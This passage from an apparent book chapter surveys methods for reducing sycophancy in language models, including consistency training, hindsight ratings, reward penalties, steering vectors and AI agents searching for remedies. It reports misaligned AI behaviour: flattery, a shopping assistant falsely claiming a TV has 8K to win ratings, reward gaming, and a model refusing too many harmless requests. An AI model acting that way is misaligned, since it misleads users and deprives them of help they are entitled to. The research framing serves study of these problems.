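One early remedy is to add training examples in which the user's opinion has no bearing on the answer. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into true or false claims, for example that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. They then had an invented professor agree or disagree with each claim, whether or not it was true, and trained Google's Flan-PaLM models to answer from the label alone.

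A model can learn this rule only if it already knows whether the claim is true. Otherwise, the correct answer sometimes matches the professor's opinion and sometimes doesn't, with no pattern the model can detect, so it learns to guess. Wei and colleagues therefore removed every claim that a model got wrong when no opinion was attached. A 62-billion-parameter model scored close to 100% on a later test with this filter, but behaved erratically without it.

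After the training, the models repeated users' views on politics, philosophy and language research 4.7 to 10 percentage points less often. The new examples contained no questions of this kind, so the effect generalized to some extent. But in the smallest model, the new examples removed only 8.8 of the 26 percentage points of sycophancy that instruction tuning had added. The larger models also stopped accepting absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446 when the user endorsed them, while the smallest began to accept all of them.

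### Training a model to match its own answers

Consistency training needs no labels. The developer asks a model a plain question and records its answer, then adds a cue, such as "I like answer A", and trains the model to give the same answer as before. It minimises

loss = −Σ log π(y | x)

Here y is the model's answer to the plain question, and the sum runs over the versions x that contain a cue. The loss is smallest when the model is most likely to give its original answer despite the cue.

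*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five Google models. The researchers also tried matching the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, instead of its answers. They compared both methods with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer that the user had suggested.

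| Model | Before | Matching answers | Matching activations | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 72.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 73.0% |

Training models to match target answers reduced sycophancy in every model and had little downside. Gemini's score on a general knowledge test fell from 90.3% to 89.1%. DPO used the same target answers and worked best on the smallest model, but it made Gemini considerably more sycophantic. So a method that helps a small model may make a large one worse. The source of the answers also matters. When the researchers trained Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its knowledge score fell to 66.4% and it became more sycophantic.

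If a model answers the plain question wrongly, consistency training teaches it to keep giving the wrong answer. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites evidence that the method can worsen misalignment a model already has. The training would also do nothing against a stock spiel, because a model that gives everyone the same character sketch is already consistent.

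### Ratings that wait for the consequences

Raters might make fewer mistakes if they checked claims one by one instead of judging the answer as a whole. The crowd-workers who preferred convincing falsehoods in Sharma and colleagues' experiment could not look anything up, so checking should help with facts. It would help less with character sketches, which a paid rater can't check.

Another option is to ask for the rating later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained shopping assistants on ratings from simulated customers. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution, but only the assistant can see the full specifications. In ordinary preference training, the customer rates the conversation as soon as it ends, so the assistant can earn a high rating by falsely claiming that a television has 8K. In hindsight training, the customer gives the rating after deciding what to buy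 and learning whether it meets the requirement, so a false claim no longer helps the assistant earn a high rating.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of the two assistants. People rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 before and after learning how their purchase turned out. Utility was −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable item.

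| Measure | Immediate ratings | Hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Satisfaction before the outcome was almost the same, so a developer who relied on that measure would have missed the difference. The benefit hardly extended to sycophancy in general. On a separate sycophancy benchmark, where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685, the assistant trained on immediate ratings 0.700, and the one trained on hindsight 0.667.

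This method suits shopping because a buyer can check whether a television has 8K. A prediction about a job interview would also turn out right or wrong, but a statement about someone's character may never be tested that way. Even a clearly wrong prediction doesn't always change a client's opinion, as Freud's patient showed.

### Penalties in the reward

A developer can also lower the reward for sycophantic answers directly. In the earlier example, validating answers had a reward advantage of 0.5, and training raised their share from 20% to 65%. Subtracting 0.3 from the reward of every validating answer would limit the share to 36%, and subtracting 0.5 would keep it at 20%. Subtracting 1 would cut it to 3%, but this would also remove most of the warranted validation.

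It is better to penalize agreement that changes with the user's stated view. The developer could give the model the same question twice, with opposite opinions attached, and subtract reward when its answer follows the opinion. But a model could satisfy this rule by never changing its mind. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, argue that a single reward confuses two faults, giving in to social pressure and ignoring evidence in the prompt, so they reward resistance to pressure and responsiveness to evidence separately. This reduced sycophancy on all their measures in five models. It also reduced how often the models adopted an answer the user suggested, a kind of sycophancy they had not been trained against, by up to 17 points.

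According to *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), Papadatos and Freedman trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to detect sycophancy in a reward model's activations, and used the result to correct the reward. Picking the best of several answers by the corrected reward made the output of several open models less sycophantic without changing the models themselves. Prolonged training against the probe might favour flattery that the probe misses.

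### Steering and preventive training

Other methods act on the language model's activations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes persona vectors, which are directions in these activations that correspond to character traits. An automated procedure finds the vector for a trait, such as sycophancy, from a written description of it. Subtracting the vector from the activations while the model writes suppresses the trait.

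Preventive training instead adds the vector while the model is learning. The vector already pushes the model towards flattery, so training on data with many flattering answers should change the model itself less in that direction. After the developer removes the vector, the model should have learned the rest of the data but less of the flattery.

*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tested whether steering vectors for general roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, can replace one made specifically for sycophancy. The best role vector reduced the preference for sycophantic answers 68% as much as the sycophancy vector did in a Gemma model, and 98% as much in a Qwen model. The sceptic and judge vectors caused no errors on 16 facts, but that is a very small test, and the paper did not test the models' general abilities. The steering strength also needs to be tuned for each task.

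An informal follow-up to Ibrahim and colleagues' work on warmth tried smaller changes to about 2,500 training replies. One version added a compliment to the start of most replies and changed nothing else, while another only added emojis. The trained models then talked to a simulated user who became more and more deluded. The model trained on compliments seemed to go along with the delusions slightly more than a control model trained on the original replies.

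Training on emoji-filled replies alone made no clear difference to sycophancy. But when the training prompts told the model to be serious or professional, the same replies seemed to make it slightly more sycophantic, possibly because a model learns only obedience from replies that follow its instructions but picks up a general disposition when they contradict them. If so, asking for compliments in the training prompt might limit what a model learns from complimentary replies. The experiment did not test this, and it used only nine conversation scripts, so the small differences may be due to chance.

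Telling a model to give compliments had a larger effect than training it on replies that contained them. The edited training replies were flattering only in their first sentence, but the instruction also affected the rest of the answer.

### Instructions and release checks

Cheng and colleagues used ELEPHANT to compare instructions with changes to the model. They told models to be less validating, less indirect or less accepting of the user's framing "when it is appropriate to do so". They also rewrote users' messages in the third person and steered models towards truthfulness. Finally, they used DPO to train a small Llama model to validate, hedge or accept the user's framing only where people had done so. The table shows results for ordinary requests for advice, in percentage points above or below the human rate. The DPO results come from held-out requests.

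| Remedy | Model | Validation | Indirectness | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | GPT-4o | 56 → 71 | 78 → −14 | 34 → −58 |
| Third person | GPT-4o | 56 → 45 | 78 → 60 | 34 → 23 |
| Truthfulness steering | Llama 70B | 56 → 18 | 73 → 55 | 30 → 28 |
| DPO against validation | Llama 8B | 59 → −12 | 73 → 36 | 30 → 27 |
| DPO against all three | Llama 8B | 59 → 38 | 73 → 11 | 30 → 19 |

With the instruction, GPT-4o validated users even more than before but accepted their framing in only about 2% of cases, compared with 60% for people. Without the clause about appropriateness, models dropped validation even where it was suitable. DPO against validation also reduced it too much, to below the human level.

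Framing was hard to change. DPO aimed specifically at framing left the score at 32, about where it started. Asking GPT-4o for two opposite perspectives brought its score down to 9 points below the human rate, but someone writing about a bereavement may not want opposing views. Steering the larger Llama towards truthfulness only reduced how often it sided with both parties to a quarrel from 67% of pairs to 62%. The model trained against all three faults scored 0% on that test, but mainly because it usually failed to give the required one-word verdict.

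A release check can keep a sycophantic model from reaching users, though it doesn't change the model. After withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. ELEPHANT, an outside evaluation, found that OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5, validated users asking for advice 44 points more often than people did, compared with 56 for GPT-4o. GPT-5 was indirect 32 points more often than people, compared with 78 for GPT-4o. A release check based on these two measures would have shown progress but missed GPT-5's poor score on doubtful assumptions.

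### AI agents that search for remedies

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for better training methods. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each of ten faults, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with jailbreaks. They read the literature, proposed methods, trained a small open model for about half an hour at a time, and used the scores to improve their next attempt. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

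For sycophancy, the agents worked on Qwen3.5-2B. A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a poor result on one lowered the overall score. The best method closed 26.4% of the gap. It steered a copy of the model away from sycophancy, then trained the original to match the steered copy.

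The researchers repeated the search with fewer methods allowed, to see which part of the recipe mattered.

| What the agents could use | Overall | Feedback on users' texts | ELEPHANT's posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of public examples | 6.0% | 41.0% | 1.5% |
| Imitation of any permitted examples | 4.5% | 37.0% | 1.1% |
| The same, plus matching a frozen copy of the model | 18.7% | 61.9% | 12.9% |
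| Any permitted method | 26.4% | 67.7% | 33.3% |

Training the model to imitate good examples made its feedback less biased but hardly changed how it judged people who were in the wrong, so better examples alone may not be enough for personal questions, where cold reading matters most. The overall figure of 26.4% across the three benchmarks implies that the best method closed only about 8% of the gap on the third, which tests whether a model accepts a user's wrong answer. Each row comes from a single search, so the small difference between the first two rows means little.

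For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. However, when the researchers accepted only novel methods, the agents found one for sycophancy that did better on the benchmarks but was barely better than no training in open-ended conversations.

The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, though the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results. In a test on a much stronger model, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65% on an audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

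Alongside these gains, the small models became worse at following instructions in all ten main searches, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The researchers' safeguard allowed these drops because it rejected a version only when the loss was statistically clear. In a separate search on the larger GLM-4-32B, the highest-scoring version closed 64.5% of the gap on sycophancy and delusion, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best version they accepted closed 16.7%.

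### Coldness and reflexive disagreement

A model can look less sycophantic by being less useful. Gemini did this when the FIGS researchers told it to put accuracy first. Someone who has just lost a parent and asks how to word the announcement doesn't need flattery or a critique of their assumptions.

A model that always disagrees with the user is no more informative than one that always agrees. If a user is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, a model that always contradicts her is right on the other 30%, and its answers don't help her tell which of her beliefs are wrong. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that training against sycophancy should leave a model able to revise its answers. The model should still do so when a user objects with a good reason.

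Training data can discourage reflexive disagreement by including users who are right. The professor in Wei and colleagues' data sometimes agreed with true claims, so a model that always contradicted him would have failed. Chen and colleagues' best method against deception used pairs of examples that differed only in whether they contained a true statement or a false one. The model had to continue from the true statement and correct the false one, so it couldn't succeed by contradicting everything.

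Rewarding criticism could also bring back Hyman's recipe of praise mixed with faults that nearly everyone shares. A model rewarded for each criticism it makes could give all novelists the same criticism, and would appear less sycophantic without saying anything specific about their books.

### Rewards aimed at cold reading itself

The remedies above would not stop a model from giving everyone the same plausible character sketch or repeating a user's own facts back as insight. The measures in the previous section suggest three more rewards. None appears to have been tested in training, and a model could learn to game each of them.

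The developer could reward each true statement by the number of bits it carries, so that statements that fit fewer users earn more. A model could game this by inventing rare details, some of which might happen to be true. A penalty of 1.5 bits for each false statement would make blind guesses lose points on average, however common or rare the trait. A model with good evidence would still gain. For example, a statement that is true of one person in 20 carries 4.3 bits, and if the evidence makes it 80% likely to be true of the user, the expected gain is about 3.2 bits.

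The penalty works only if somebody recognises the invented details as false. Dean's astrology clients accepted 97% of the traits from reversed charts, so a user's agreement is not enough to show that a detail is true. The developer could instead check details against questionnaires that users completed before the reading, or ask the users' friends. Some invented details can't be checked, such as "your grandmother worried about you more than she admitted", and should earn no reward. The model could also earn bits easily by repeating rare facts the user has just supplied, such as having a sister who runs a bakery.

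**Naming the user as the source.** The model should earn no reward for restating facts the user gave it, and it should lose reward if it presents them as its own discovery. Rewarding every attribution to the user would be a mistake, because the model could fill its answers with quotations. It might also attribute its own guesses to the user, as in "you said that you resent your sister" when she only said that they had quarrelled. That could mislead her more than fishing does, since she may come to believe that she said it. A judge with the full conversation can catch false attributions by checking the transcript, which is much easier than checking whether a description fits the user.

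**Admitting a wrong guess.** If admitting a mistake earned points, a model could make bad guesses on purpose and then apologise for them. Admitting a mistake should therefore lose points, but fewer than evading it. For example, a correct guess could earn 2 points, a wrong guess could lose 1 if the model admits the mistake and 3 if it reinterprets the guess, and not guessing could score 0. A model that admits its mistakes would then gain points on average only by guessing when it is more than one-third sure. Training would also need the wrong-guess test's safeguards against vague guesses and automatic apologies, and a guess that nothing could contradict would earn no points.

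These rewards would need enough weight to offset users' approval. In the invented example from the swap test, the general reading A had an owner's rating of 4.3 and a difference of 0.1, and the specific reading B had 4.0 and 1.5. If the developer added one-tenth of the difference to the owner's rating, A would still score higher, by 4.31 to 4.15. With three-tenths, B would score higher, by 4.45 to 4.33.
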